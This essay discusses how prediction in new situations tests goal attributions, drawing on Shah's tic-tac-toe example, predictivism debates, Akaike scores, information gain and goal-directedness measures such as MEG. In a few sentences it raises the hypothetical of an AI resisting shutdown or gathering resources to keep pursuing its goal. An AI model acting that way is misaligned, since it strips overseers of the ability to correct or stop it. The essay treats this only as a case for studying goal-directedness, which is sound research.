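# Prediction in New Situations as a Test of Goal Attributions

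## The objection that any behavior fits some goal, and the proposed test

A goal attribution is the claim that a system's behavior is directed at a stated goal. People make such claims about one another, animals, companies and computer programs, as when they say that a cat wants to go out or that a chess program is trying to win. The practical reason for making them is to predict behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) write in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if an artificial agent behaves as if it had a certain goal or belief, people can form reasonable expectations about what it will do in untested situations.

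It is not obvious that such a claim has any content, and explaining why requires a few terms from the theory of decision-making. Theorists usually picture a system and its surroundings as taking turns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which the agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a number called a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions change the environment's state. A *reward function* or *utility function* assigns numbers to states, actions or outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. To call a system a maximizer is to claim that it acts to get the highest number it can. The *planner* is the procedure, perfect or flawed, that turns a goal and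 beliefs into actions.

For a delivery driver, the policy is which way she turns at each junction, the dynamics are the road network, the utility function might give a higher number to an earlier arrival, and the planner is her way of finding a route. Someone following her van sees only the turns. If she makes a strange turn, she may be heading somewhere else, wrongly believe that a road is closed, or be bad at directions. A goal therefore predicts nothing without assumptions about beliefs and planning ability, so from here on "goal attribution" means a goal together with those assumptions.

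### The twitching robot

A robot with a random number generator driving its motors might only twitch, with nothing in it that represents the future or compares outcomes. Someone can still write down a utility function that gives the maximum score to exactly the twitches the robot makes and zero to anything else. The robot maximizes that function. If the robot breaks down, someone can choose a function that gives the maximum score to that breakdown too.

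The same method works for a person or a rock. Katja Grace notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) that this observation is old. It became a standard reference in AI safety after the researcher Rohin Shah used it in 2018. He was responding to an argument that, roughly, theorems about rational choice show that any sufficiently competent agent will look like a maximizer of expected utility (utility averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and that such maximizers are dangerous. Shah replied that everything looks like a maximizer of some utility function, so knowing that a machine is one doesn't help anyone predict whether it will gather resources or resist a shutdown.

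A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to guard its power supply, and a very capable one could be dangerous. The robot in the example has no such reason. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because both fit the robot's behavior as long as everyone leaves it alone. If somebody tried to unplug it, only a robot with the lifetime goal would have a reason to resist.

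Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic and identified the problem with a utility function made to fit behavior after the fact. Nobody can use it to predict the next twitch, because it can't be specified until the twitch has happened. Fernandez compared it to explaining an event by saying "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

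### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

In a companion post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah suggests what a goal attribution should provide. He compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the rules to run minimax from the current position. It works through every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. The other looks up its move in a table that lists minimax's choice for every position. The two programs therefore play identically, and nobody could tell them apart from a record of ordinary games, however long.

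Then someone reverses the rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player uses the new rule in its calculation and still plays perfectly. The lookup-table player makes its old moves and, in Shah's words, loses to "any opponent with half a brain". Only the minimax player looks as if it was trying to win all along, although their earlier games did not reveal this difference.

Shah generalizes from this that an agent is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behavior in new situations by working out which behavior best achieves that goal. He notes that a familiar worry about AI already has this form. The worry is that a machine will stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. This predicts what the machine will do in a situation it has not yet met, based entirely on its supposed goal.

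A goal attribution is informative to the extent that, combined with stated beliefs and planning ability, it predicts different behavior from its rivals in situations outside the data. Rivals are other attributions that fit the observed behavior equally well. The comparison can also include a direct behavior model, such as the lookup table, which maps situations to actions without positing a goal.

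A goal attribution can be informative and still be false, like the claim that the lookup-table player wants to win under whatever rules are in force, which one reversed game refutes. The utility function made to order for the twitching robot is never at risk of being refuted. The test's reference to beliefs also matters, because a minimax player that hasn't been told about the new rule will line up three marks and lose, just as the lookup table does, even though its goal hasn't changed.

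Shah's example doesn't distinguish between two of the candidates, though. After the reversal, the lookup-table player makes exactly the same moves as a perfect player whose goal is to get three in a row, whatever the scoring. So the reversed rule counts against "it wants to win" but not against "it wants three in a row". Distinguishing that goal from the lookup table requires a change in the dynamics. Suppose each mark now drops to the lowest free square in its column. A player that wants three in a row and knows about the change will replan, while the table will still list the old squares. In the following comparison, both goal-directed players plan perfectly and know the current rules.

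| Candidate | Ordinary game | Three in a row loses | Marks drop down the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win under the current rules | Standard perfect play | Avoids three in a row | Replans for falling marks |
| Wants three in a row | Standard perfect play | Still tries for three in a row | Replans for falling marks |
| Lookup table | Standard perfect play | Still makes its old moves | Still makes its old moves |

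An older forum essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, gives a similar example. Its robot runs a program that finds anything that appears blue and shoots it with a laser. An onlooker might conclude that the robot wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. A blue hologram would show that it doesn't have this goal, because the robot would shoot at the image instead of the projector producing it.

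People also apply the test to existing programs. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post from February 2026, grants that "trying to win" explains a chess program's choices among legal moves very well, but argues that the description fails outside that domain. The program does not object when an opponent moves illegally, bait weaker players into mistakes or look for more games to win. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, drew a different conclusion. He argued that chess programs do pursue a goal and are safe because they can do so little.

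He has a point about at least some of this evidence. A program that can only output legal chess moves cannot arrange another game, whatever it wants, so its failure to do so is little evidence against the claim that it is trying to win. It could bait its opponent, but a program that assumes a perfect opponent has no reason to set a trap that such an opponent would see. Given those beliefs and abilities, we wouldn't expect either behavior from a program that was trying to win. The post has a stronger case against the broader claim that the program wants to win games the way a keen human player does and would act on that wish if it could, since nothing in its play supports extending the attribution that far.

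### Meaning and evidence

The idea that prediction tests goal attributions often combines two claims. The first, about meaning, is that attributing a goal to a system is just describing how it would behave across situations, and a complete description leaves nothing more to say. The second, about evidence, is that a goal is a further fact, perhaps about the system's internal workings, and successful prediction is a good sign that one has identified it. Shah seems to lean toward the first when he writes that talk of an agent's goal "is meant to allow us to predict" how the agent will generalize. But many people who like the test hold only the second.

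The difference shows when two attributions agree about every possible situation. On the meaning view they are one claim in two wordings. On the evidence view one of them could be true and the other false, with no behavior to reveal which. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) leaves room for both possibilities. It notes that many similar attributions of belief might give identical predictions in the situations people care about, and adds that there may be no "ground truth" about which of them a system really has. (The situations people care about are of course far fewer than all the possible ones, so agreement there would not make two attributions equivalent even on the meaning view.)

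It also affects what one could learn by looking inside a system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides research on goal-directedness into a behavioral approach, which justifies talk of mental states by its usefulness for explaining and predicting behavior, and a mechanistic approach, which looks for signs of goals inside the system, such as in a neural network's activations. If the meaning view is right, looking inside can only help people predict behavior sooner or better, but if goals are further facts, it could settle a question that behavior leaves open.

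The evidence view is quite natural in a simulation, because the programmer knows what the agent's goal is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers an agent's desire, belief and goal from its path through an environment, and during training the simulator supplies the correct value of all three. Even there, the method assumes that desires and beliefs generate the behavior or at least can represent it. The paper acknowledges that where this assumption fails, the things to infer are not well defined. For a cat or a commercial AI system, nobody has the correct values to check an inference against.

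The test assumes only that a goal attribution that predicts nothing new has no empirical content. This assumption does not require the full meaning view, and someone who thinks goals are real internal states can accept it too.

### Shah's own reservations

Shah offers two readings of a goal attribution that predicts well. Its success may be a fact about the agent, in that assuming the goal gives precise and accurate predictions in new situations. Or it may reflect the observer's ignorance, because people know so little about the system that "it is pursuing a goal" is the best model they have, even though it is a poor one.

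He illustrates the second reading with cases where explaining something by a goal became less appealing as people learned more. Before people understood natural selection, they credited the complexity of living things to a designer. Afterwards they could predict things they could not have predicted from a purpose, such as the timescale of evolutionary change. His other example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it learned can guess that it has never met the trick of standing still to turn invisible and will probably handle it badly. Knowing only that the program is trying to win would not help anyone predict that weakness.

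Fernandez's definition is open to this objection. He says a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by modeling it as maximizing some utility function, where "best" can mean quickest to compute or shortest to write as a program. Shah replied that many people without technical training have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry that it will take over the world.

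The laptop example shows that an observer's best model can be a bad one. But a goal-based model can also remain the best one after the observer learns how the system works. In Fernandez's chess example, a person with the program's source code would usually do better to ask what move wins than to compute the program's next move on paper. The two readings therefore need different checks. A test has to measure how accurate the goal-based prediction is, and also how it compares with what a better-informed observer could predict without mentioning a goal.

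Shah's frankest reservation is about which goals should count. One could always describe the lookup-table player as trying to act according to its table, and that goal would predict its behavior in every new position and under every change of rule. Shah calls this "a weird complicated goal" and suggests that maybe it doesn't count. He thinks human well-being should count, while following a particular policy or picking actions that start with the letter A should not, but he admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. This is a large gap, because without some limit on goals, one can still find a goal to fit any behavior, much as with the twitching robot.

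The gap also affects a concession Shah made later. In an exchange of comments, a critic objected that the slogan "all behavior can be rationalized" was misleading, since people can often predict quite well what a system would do in circumstances that have not arisen. The critic gave the example of a bacterium searching for food with limited resources. Treating it as an efficient maximizer yields definite claims that could turn out to be wrong. Shah agreed that utility maximization is not vacuous once one specifies counterfactual behavior, and that the extra assumptions needed for a particular system, such as what counts as a limited resource, are often easy to supply. He maintained that the abstract argument from rationality to danger still fails without them.

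To have content, a claim about a system's goal must draw on counterfactual behavior and also restrict what the utility function may reward, for example to food gathered rather than movements made. Without that restriction, one can take a complete list of what the system would do in every circumstance and write a utility function that rewards each action on the list. The restriction has to come from somewhere other than the record of behavior.

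Anyone who wants to use the test must first decide whether a tic-tac-toe position is new if the observer has recorded only its mirror image, or whether a new situation has to differ in some deeper way. They must also decide which rivals an attribution has to beat, since "it wants to win" may do well against a table but not against "it wants three in a row." If one attribution implies that a player will probably block and another implies that it certainly will, they need a rule for how much more credit the second gets when the player blocks and how much it loses when the player doesn't. If several attributions keep predicting correctly after every change that anyone can think of, it is an open question whether there is still a fact about which goal the system has.

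## Why a prediction may count for more than a fit made afterwards

Fernandez objected that nobody can write down the twitching robot's utility function until the robot has twitched. Explaining why that is a defect is harder than it looks, because if evidence supports a hypothesis by agreeing with it, it isn't obvious why it should matter which came first.

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it. The view that it does is called *predictivism*. The alternative to prediction is *accommodation*, in which people fit a hypothesis to evidence they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early exchange between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result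 cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not give them much weight.

Karl Popper complained that Marxists and Freudians could adjust their explanations to suit any event. The utility function constructed to fit the robot's behavior has the same fault. Popper admired theories that risked being wrong, but he didn't think a successful prediction made a theory probable, since he thought no evidence could do that.

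### Three senses of "novel"

In the simplest sense, evidence is novel if people learned of it after someone proposed the hypothesis. This makes support depend on dates, and scientists don't seem to reason that way. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but physicists still counted it as strong support for the theory.

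Elie Zahar, who raised this case in 1973, proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. His discussion of Mercury also suggested a slightly different idea, which John Worrall developed and most later writers adopted. On this view, evidence is *use-novel* if nobody used it to build the hypothesis. Alan Musgrave instead counted a fact as novel if the best available rival theory gives no reason to expect it.

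Suppose someone follows the delivery driver for six turns, decides she is heading for the hospital, and then finds a recording of the rest of her trip, made the day before. The remaining turns are use-novel even though they are old. But if the school is on the same road as the hospital, they are not novel in Musgrave's sense. The observer may then predict every one correctly and still have no reason to prefer the hospital to the school.

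Use-novelty has its own problem, which Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* takes from Musgrave. Suppose one observer names the hospital after six turns and another names it after ten. They hold the same hypothesis, yet the last four turns seem to support it only for the first observer. In response, Worrall asks whether anyone *needed* the evidence to arrive at the hypothesis. If six turns are enough to pick out the hospital, the last four support it for both observers, whatever either had in mind.

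### What a run of correct predictions is evidence of

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) defends predictivism with a thought experiment. A coin is tossed 99 times, and the results appear random. One person watches, then reports the 99 results and predicts heads for the next toss. A second person wrote down all 100 results before the first toss, got the first 99 right, and also predicted heads for the last. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first person's case and near 1 in the second's, although both people gave the same 100 results.

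Maher's explanation is that the 99 successes are evidence of a reliable method. In the simplest version, a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. If r is the probability that the method is reliable, the last guess is correct with probability r + (1 − r) × 1/2. Reading back known results barely changes r, which starts close to zero. The probability of predicting 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even someone who initially thought that one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses should now be nearly certain that this predictor can.

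He finds the same pattern in chemistry. Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 covered 62 elements and had gaps, from which he described three undiscovered elements in detail. Chemists were skeptical until someone found the first, and after the second they expected the third. Two more elements on top of 62 is a small increase in evidence, so Maher thinks that the correct predictions changed their opinion of Mendeleyev's method. (Historians and philosophers still argue about how much the order of events mattered to chemists at the time.)

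Marc Lange varied the coin example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In that case, the person who only watched the tosses is about as believable about the hundredth as the person who predicted them all. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the hypothesis ties the results together or just lists them. If it just lists them, being right about the early results is no evidence that it is right about the later ones. The robot's utility function is a list in this sense, because a reward for the first ten twitches has no bearing on the eleventh.

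Roger White asks how a theorist came to pick a theory that fits the data. If she designed it to fit, that explains her success, which is then no evidence of good judgment. If she didn't, her success is evidence that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth, much as repeated hits are evidence that an archer is good.

These arguments support goal attributions less directly than they support forecasts. The coin predictor's hypothesis is only about how the coin will land, whereas a goal attribution is also about why the behavior occurs. An observer might predict a chess program's next ten moves because she has seen a list of its openings. Her success would show that she can predict the program reliably, but not that the goal she names has anything to do with her success.

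### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the trouble with accommodation is overfitting. Data contain accidents as well as patterns, and a hypothesis with enough adjustable parts will fit the accidents too. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it has no safeguard against this. For example, they compare Penny Predictor, who forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, with Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data first. If we know nothing else about their theories, Penny's success is a reason to think she has not overfitted.

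One safeguard is the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that estimates how well a model will predict new data. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus 1 for each adjustable parameter. Roche and Sober illustrate it in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* with 15 points on a graph. A polynomial with 15 parameters passes through all of them and scores 0 − 15 = −15. A straight line with random error has three parameters. If its best version gives the data a probability of 2/3, it scores −0.405 − 3 = −3.405, so we should expect the line to predict better despite its worse fit.

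They then apply the score to a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at small pellets. One hypothesis is that a certain state of the frog's brain responds to flies, which implies that the frog makes mistakes. Another connects the same state to ten different patterns on the retina. The fly hypothesis gives the data a probability of only 1/10, against 9/10 for the retinal one, but it scores higher (−3.303 against −10.105) because it has one parameter instead of ten. The example is about what a brain state represents, but attributing goals involves the same trade-off between fit and number of parameters, so the hypothesis that the frog wants flies and sometimes errs may predict better than a description that accounts for every snap.

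But the score estimates predictive accuracy, and Roche and Sober point out that a model known to be false can still score better than a true one. Someone who thinks goals are real internal states therefore can't identify the true goal from the score. The number of parameters also isn't always a good guide to prediction. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that models can fit noisy data exactly without generalizing badly.

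Deborah Mayo explains the appeal of prediction in terms of how severely it tests a hypothesis. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it passes a test that it would probably have failed had it been false. She describes a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs to check, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so a researcher who picked them out afterwards would not have tested them severely. Similarly, someone who tries dozens of goals against one short record of behavior is likely to find one that fits by chance, so the fit does not severely test that goal.

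But Mayo also shows that a hypothesis built from data can pass a severe test on the same data. If a teacher computes a class's average exam score from the students' results, her claim about the average is certain to match them. The results still support her claim strongly, because a false average would not have matched them.

### The view that only the hypothesis and the evidence matter

Mayo's example counts against Ronald Giere's extreme position that evidence used to build a hypothesis gives it no support. In a similar example from Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share of black tickets in the urn from the share among those drawn. The estimate comes directly from the data, and the data support it very well.

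Howson follows John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary." Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. Keynes thought that people wrongly credited this extra support to the timing of the prediction. If someone merely guesses and turns out to be right, having guessed before seeing the data adds no support.

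Howson makes the point with two theories that start out equally probable. One implies a certain result. The other has an adjustable constant, which its supporters set using the result. The version with the constant filled in is more specific than the original theory, so it cannot have started out more probable. After the result comes in, it still cannot be more probable than the theory that implied the result all along, and this calculation does not depend on the order of events.

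Each side concedes a good deal. Maher grants that prediction has no special value when people already know how reliable a method is. Hitchcock and Sober agree that if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can compute the scores of both theories, it makes no difference who saw which data first. Among the opponents, Collins, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that a successful prediction can reveal something about a theory's structure and so give an additional reason to believe it. White, however, argues that prediction would matter even to a fully informed scientist, because nobody can see exactly how reliable their own principles of reasoning are.

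Keynes and Howson seem right about the ideal case, in which an observer knows every hypothesis that was available and how plausible each one was beforehand. People who attribute goals rarely know all of this.

### Ten choices

Suppose the driver comes to ten junctions and turns left or right at each, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of turns. The claim that she is maximizing some utility function, with no limit on which, is consistent with all of them. If we spread the claim's probability evenly, each sequence gets 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

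Suppose the claim that she is heading for the hospital predicts a particular turn at each of the ten junctions with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, to allow for slips. Under this claim, the full predicted sequence has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If she makes exactly those turns, they favor the hospital claim over the unlimited family by about 357 to 1. One wrong turn cuts the ratio to about 40 to 1, and two cut it to about 4 to 1. With three wrong turns, the evidence favors the unlimited family.

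One utility function in the family rewards exactly the turns she made and gives them a probability of 1, which is better than 0.35. But it was only one of 1,024 candidates, and nothing singled it out before she drove. Because the family could fit any set of turns, its probability was spread across all of them, which lowers the probability that the family as a whole gave to the turns she made.

The calculation does not depend on when the observer names the hospital. If she names it only after the tenth turn, but it was the one address on the driver's delivery sheet, the ratio is still 357 to 1. Suppose instead that she had 20 equally likely destinations in mind and would have named whichever one fitted. If only the hospital makes these turns at all likely, the ratio falls to about 18 to 1. If she had a destination ready for every possible sequence, her claim that the driver was going somewhere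 gives the observed turns a probability of 1/1,024, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

A driver who tossed a coin at each junction would also have a 1/1,024 chance of making any given sequence of turns. So in that last case the turns favor the hospital over the other destinations, but they are no evidence that the driver had a destination. Worrall calls this kind of support conditional. His favorite example is Philip Gosse's theory that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in it. Fossils may give a creationist a reason to accept Gosse's version, but they don't support creationism itself. Similarly, a record of behavior can help someone choose among possible goals without supporting the assumption that the system has one.

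### Where the flexibility hides

People who name a goal afterwards usually keep one goal, rather than choosing from a list of 1,024 candidates, and excuse each turn that doesn't fit it by adjusting the driver's supposed beliefs or planning ability. An observer who can add or withhold such an excuse at each of ten junctions can make "she is heading for the hospital" fit all 1,024 sequences. Because the attribution still sounds like one simple claim, the observer and her audience may not notice that it could have been made to fit any sequence.

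Counting parameters doesn't always expose this. The claim that the driver wants to make exactly this series of turns has no adjustable parts and fits perfectly, so its Akaike score is 0, the highest possible. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* discusses models rigged in this way and recommends comparing only models that one had a positive reason to consider independently of the current data. A delivery sheet gives such a reason to consider the hospital as the driver's goal, but only the turns themselves suggest the goal of making exactly those turns.

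After a test, it is hard for anyone to reconstruct honestly which goals and excuses they would have accepted. An observer can address this by writing down the goal, the beliefs, the planning ability and the predicted action before the test, with a probability for the action. For the reversed tic-tac-toe game, she might write that the program wants to win, knows that three in a row now loses, and searches every line of play to the end. She might therefore predict, with a probability of 0.95, that it will avoid completing a row whenever it has another move that doesn't lose. She should also list the other goals she considered and every situation she plans to try.

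Scientists call this preregistration, and Choi argues that every kind of predictivist has a reason to want it. He imagines a researcher who plans 35 coin tosses but reports only 20 of them, chosen so that heads and tails alternate. Only the original plan would reveal the omission. The evidence that preregistration works is mixed, because researchers often depart from their plans. Choi finds better evidence for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone collects data. These studies report fewer positive results than ordinary ones, as one would expect if they leave less room for selection.

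Data can still be manipulated or fabricated after a prediction is written down. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that this is less likely when the hypothesis comes after the data. A sensible precaution is to have someone other than the predictor record what the system does.

An observer whose prediction fails may still revise the attribution. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the astronomer John Adams kept Newton's theory of gravitation and proposed an unseen planet to explain the difference. This revision gained support when Gottfried Galle found Neptune. Someone who explains a driver's wrong turn by saying that she thought the road was closed can likewise predict that she will take that road once she hears it is open, and then test the prediction by telling her.

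## Comparing attributions that agree on past behavior

Suppose a robot in an office building has always driven down the same corridor. Its charger and the building's exit are both at the far end. Its trips fit the claim that it seeks the charger, the claim that it seeks the exit, and a direct behavior model in which it repeats a stored route. Watching more trips under the same conditions would not help anyone choose among them.

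To compare these candidates, an observer must first turn each one into probabilities over actions. For "it seeks the charger", she might assume that the robot can detect where the charger is, takes the shortest open path and errs at some fixed rate. For the stored route, she only has to assume an error rate.

The simplest way to model errors is to assume that the robot makes a fixed share of its moves at random. Another way is to treat it as *soft-optimal*, so that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × value), where an action's value is the utility it brings on average. At β = 0, the robot acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably, and its remaining mistakes mostly lose little utility.

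### The moved charger

The observer then looks for a situation in which the candidates make different predictions. Suppose someone moves the charger to the end of another corridor and leaves the exit where it was. "Seek the charger" gives a probability of 0.9 that the robot will go to the charger's new location, "seek the exit" gives 0.1, and "repeat the route" gives 0.05.

Statisticians compare possible tests by their *expected information gain*, which is how much a result should reduce, on average, the observer's uncertainty about which candidate is right. To calculate it, she starts with her uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if she knew which candidate was right. If she thinks the three are equally likely, her overall probability that the robot goes to the new place is 0.35, which gives 0.93 bits of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty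 of a fair coin toss. If she knew which candidate was right, an average of 0.41 bits would remain, so she should expect to gain about 0.53 bits by moving the charger. She would gain almost nothing by repainting the corridor, because all three candidates still predict the usual trip.

She moves the charger and watches five runs. The robot goes to the new place in four of them.

| Candidate | Probability of the new place on each run | Probability of the five results | Natural logarithm |
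|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the charger | 0.9 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0656 | −2.72 |
| Seek the exit | 0.1 | 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009 | −9.32 |
| Repeat the route | 0.05 | 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0000059 | −12.03 |

The results favor the charger over the exit by 729 to 1 and over the stored route by about 11,000 to 1. The last column gives the *log likelihood*, which is the usual way to report such scores because the logarithms for separate runs add up.

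This rule also determines how much credit a confident prediction gets. If "seek the charger" had given the new place a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would have gained a little on each of the four successes and lost much more on the miss. Its probability for the five results would have been about seven times lower. With a probability of 1, it would have scored zero.

The ratios show how far the observer should move from her starting opinion. If she began by thinking the stored route 100 times as likely as the charger, she should now think the charger about 110 times as likely as the stored route. The ratios are correct only if the runs are independent. If the robot chose its destination on the first run and mostly copied that choice afterwards, the later runs would add little evidence, and the ratio between charger and exit would be closer to the 9 to 1 from a single successful run.

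The table also favors the exit over the stored route by about 15 to 1, but this ratio comes entirely from the error rates she assumed. Both candidates predict the old corridor, so she would have to move the exit to tell them apart.

### When a goal account is earned

The robot's four trips to the new place count against one particular mechanical explanation, but not against the rule "drive toward the charger's infrared signal". That rule also gives the new place a probability of 0.9, so it would predict every run exactly as well as "seek the charger" does.

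To deal with such ties, Jonathan Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a goal account is legitimate only if it unifies a class of behavior that no single mechanical generalization covers. The account that a thermostat tries to keep the room near 68 degrees fails this condition, because its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and this explains everything the thermostat does. Bennett concludes that the goal account is false. He would say the same of a chameleon catching flies if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement turned out to control all of this behavior.

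An animal that hunts rabbits runs, digs, climbs or keeps still, and it responds to various sights, sounds and smells. The movements are alike mainly in that each is likely to get it a rabbit, and the signals in that each is evidence of how to get one. Describing the animal in terms of muscles and stimuli would take a long list, but attributing the goal to it lets us predict that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

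Bennett applies the same reasoning to choosing between two goals. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It may want the other monkeys to believe that there is a leopard, or only want them to climb trees. If it also cries when they are already in trees, wanting them to climb doesn't explain every cry, but wanting them to be in trees does, so we don't need to assume that the monkey is thinking about beliefs.

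Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition unfairly excludes a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that such a creature meets the condition if many kinds of clue set off its one movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that the creature is pursuing a goal. He also accepts that a creature can meet the condition to a greater or lesser degree.

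Unity alone doesn't justify a prediction, though. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and all of them happen to elect their councils by ward. "Joe hates cities with wards" covers every case so far but gives no reason to expect him to hate another city with wards. To predict behavior from a goal, we need some reason to think that the pattern is not a coincidence. For an animal, evolution can provide one. If many of its habits survived because they got food, other habits that get food have probably survived too. An animal's ability to learn from experience, or a designer's intention, can also provide such a reason.

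For the robot, Bennett's condition means that the observer should consider the infrared rule as a rival explanation and look for a change under which the rule and the goal predict different behavior. She could block the direct path, so that the robot must first drive away from the signal to reach the charger, or switch off the signal and show the robot the charger's position on a map. The goal account becomes harder to replace each time the robot reaches the charger in a way that needs a different mechanical explanation.

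### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how much a goal helps to predict behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal-based model with random choice. For every level of success that an agent could have at a given goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond the goal and its level of success. In the standard decision problems they study, these policies are exactly the soft-optimal ones, one for each value of β. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

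MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)],

where p(action) is the probability that the soft-optimal model gives to the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions. If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the model move toward the cheese 80 percent of the time too. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

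Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, because the best β halves. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect, so a mouse in a maze without cheese scores zero for cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes behavioral measures for failing to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it, and that criticism applies here if the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides. On that reading, the zero means only that this maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

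If the goal is unknown, their method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. To avoid the trivial utility function that rewards whatever the system does, they can restrict the class to functions that don't reward the system's own actions. Such a function might reward positions in a maze but not the movements that lead there.

MEG measures fit to observed behavior, with β (and sometimes the utility function) chosen to suit that behavior. In one MEG experiment, an agent crossed a small grid toward a region of rewarded squares. When the region had four squares, the true reward scored 18.9, but the utility function found by the search scored about 35. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares fitted better. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the general problem with the example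 of a mouse that may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. In the grid, blocking the nearest squares would help distinguish the two goals, because an agent with the wider goal would go to one of the other rewarded squares.

MacDermott and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, but their score is easy to adapt. An observer can fit the utility function and β to the old behavior, then keep both fixed in a new maze. If the mouse again goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is again 0.19. If it now moves at random, the score is −0.22, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary MEG would refit β to the new behavior, giving β = 0 and a score of zero, so it can never show that a goal-based prediction did worse than chance.

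### Agents and devices

Random choice is a weak rival, since a simple reflex can beat it too. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare goals with mechanical rules. They start with equal probabilities that a system is an "agent", which optimizes some utility function, or a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs. Each side is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. If G is the probability that the agent mixture gives to the observed path and D is the probability from the device mixture, then by Bayes' rule

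P(agent | path) = G / (G + D).

One test compared two explanations for how an object moved around a grid with four colored balloons. The object could be an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes erred, or a device that chose each move from what was directly in front of it and the move it had just made. About 10¹⁴ different device rules are possible without errors. A path straight to one balloon favored the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. Running in circles and turning at every wall both strongly favored the device explanation. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few device rules would have got it there.

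Orseau and colleagues would treat some of Bennett's cases differently. They regard the thermostat as borderline because "keep the temperature near the setting" and "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple, while Bennett prefers the mechanical account in such cases. They also discuss the network in the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

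Their method scores the observed path, as MEG does, but makes less use of hindsight. The probability that a mixture gives to a whole path is the product of its predictions for each step from the steps before it, so later steps can't improve a hypothesis's score for an earlier one. All the steps still come from the same grid, and none of the devices can store a long route, so an object that had memorized its way to a balloon would probably look like an agent. Telling the two apart would require moving the balloon and checking whether the object still went to it.

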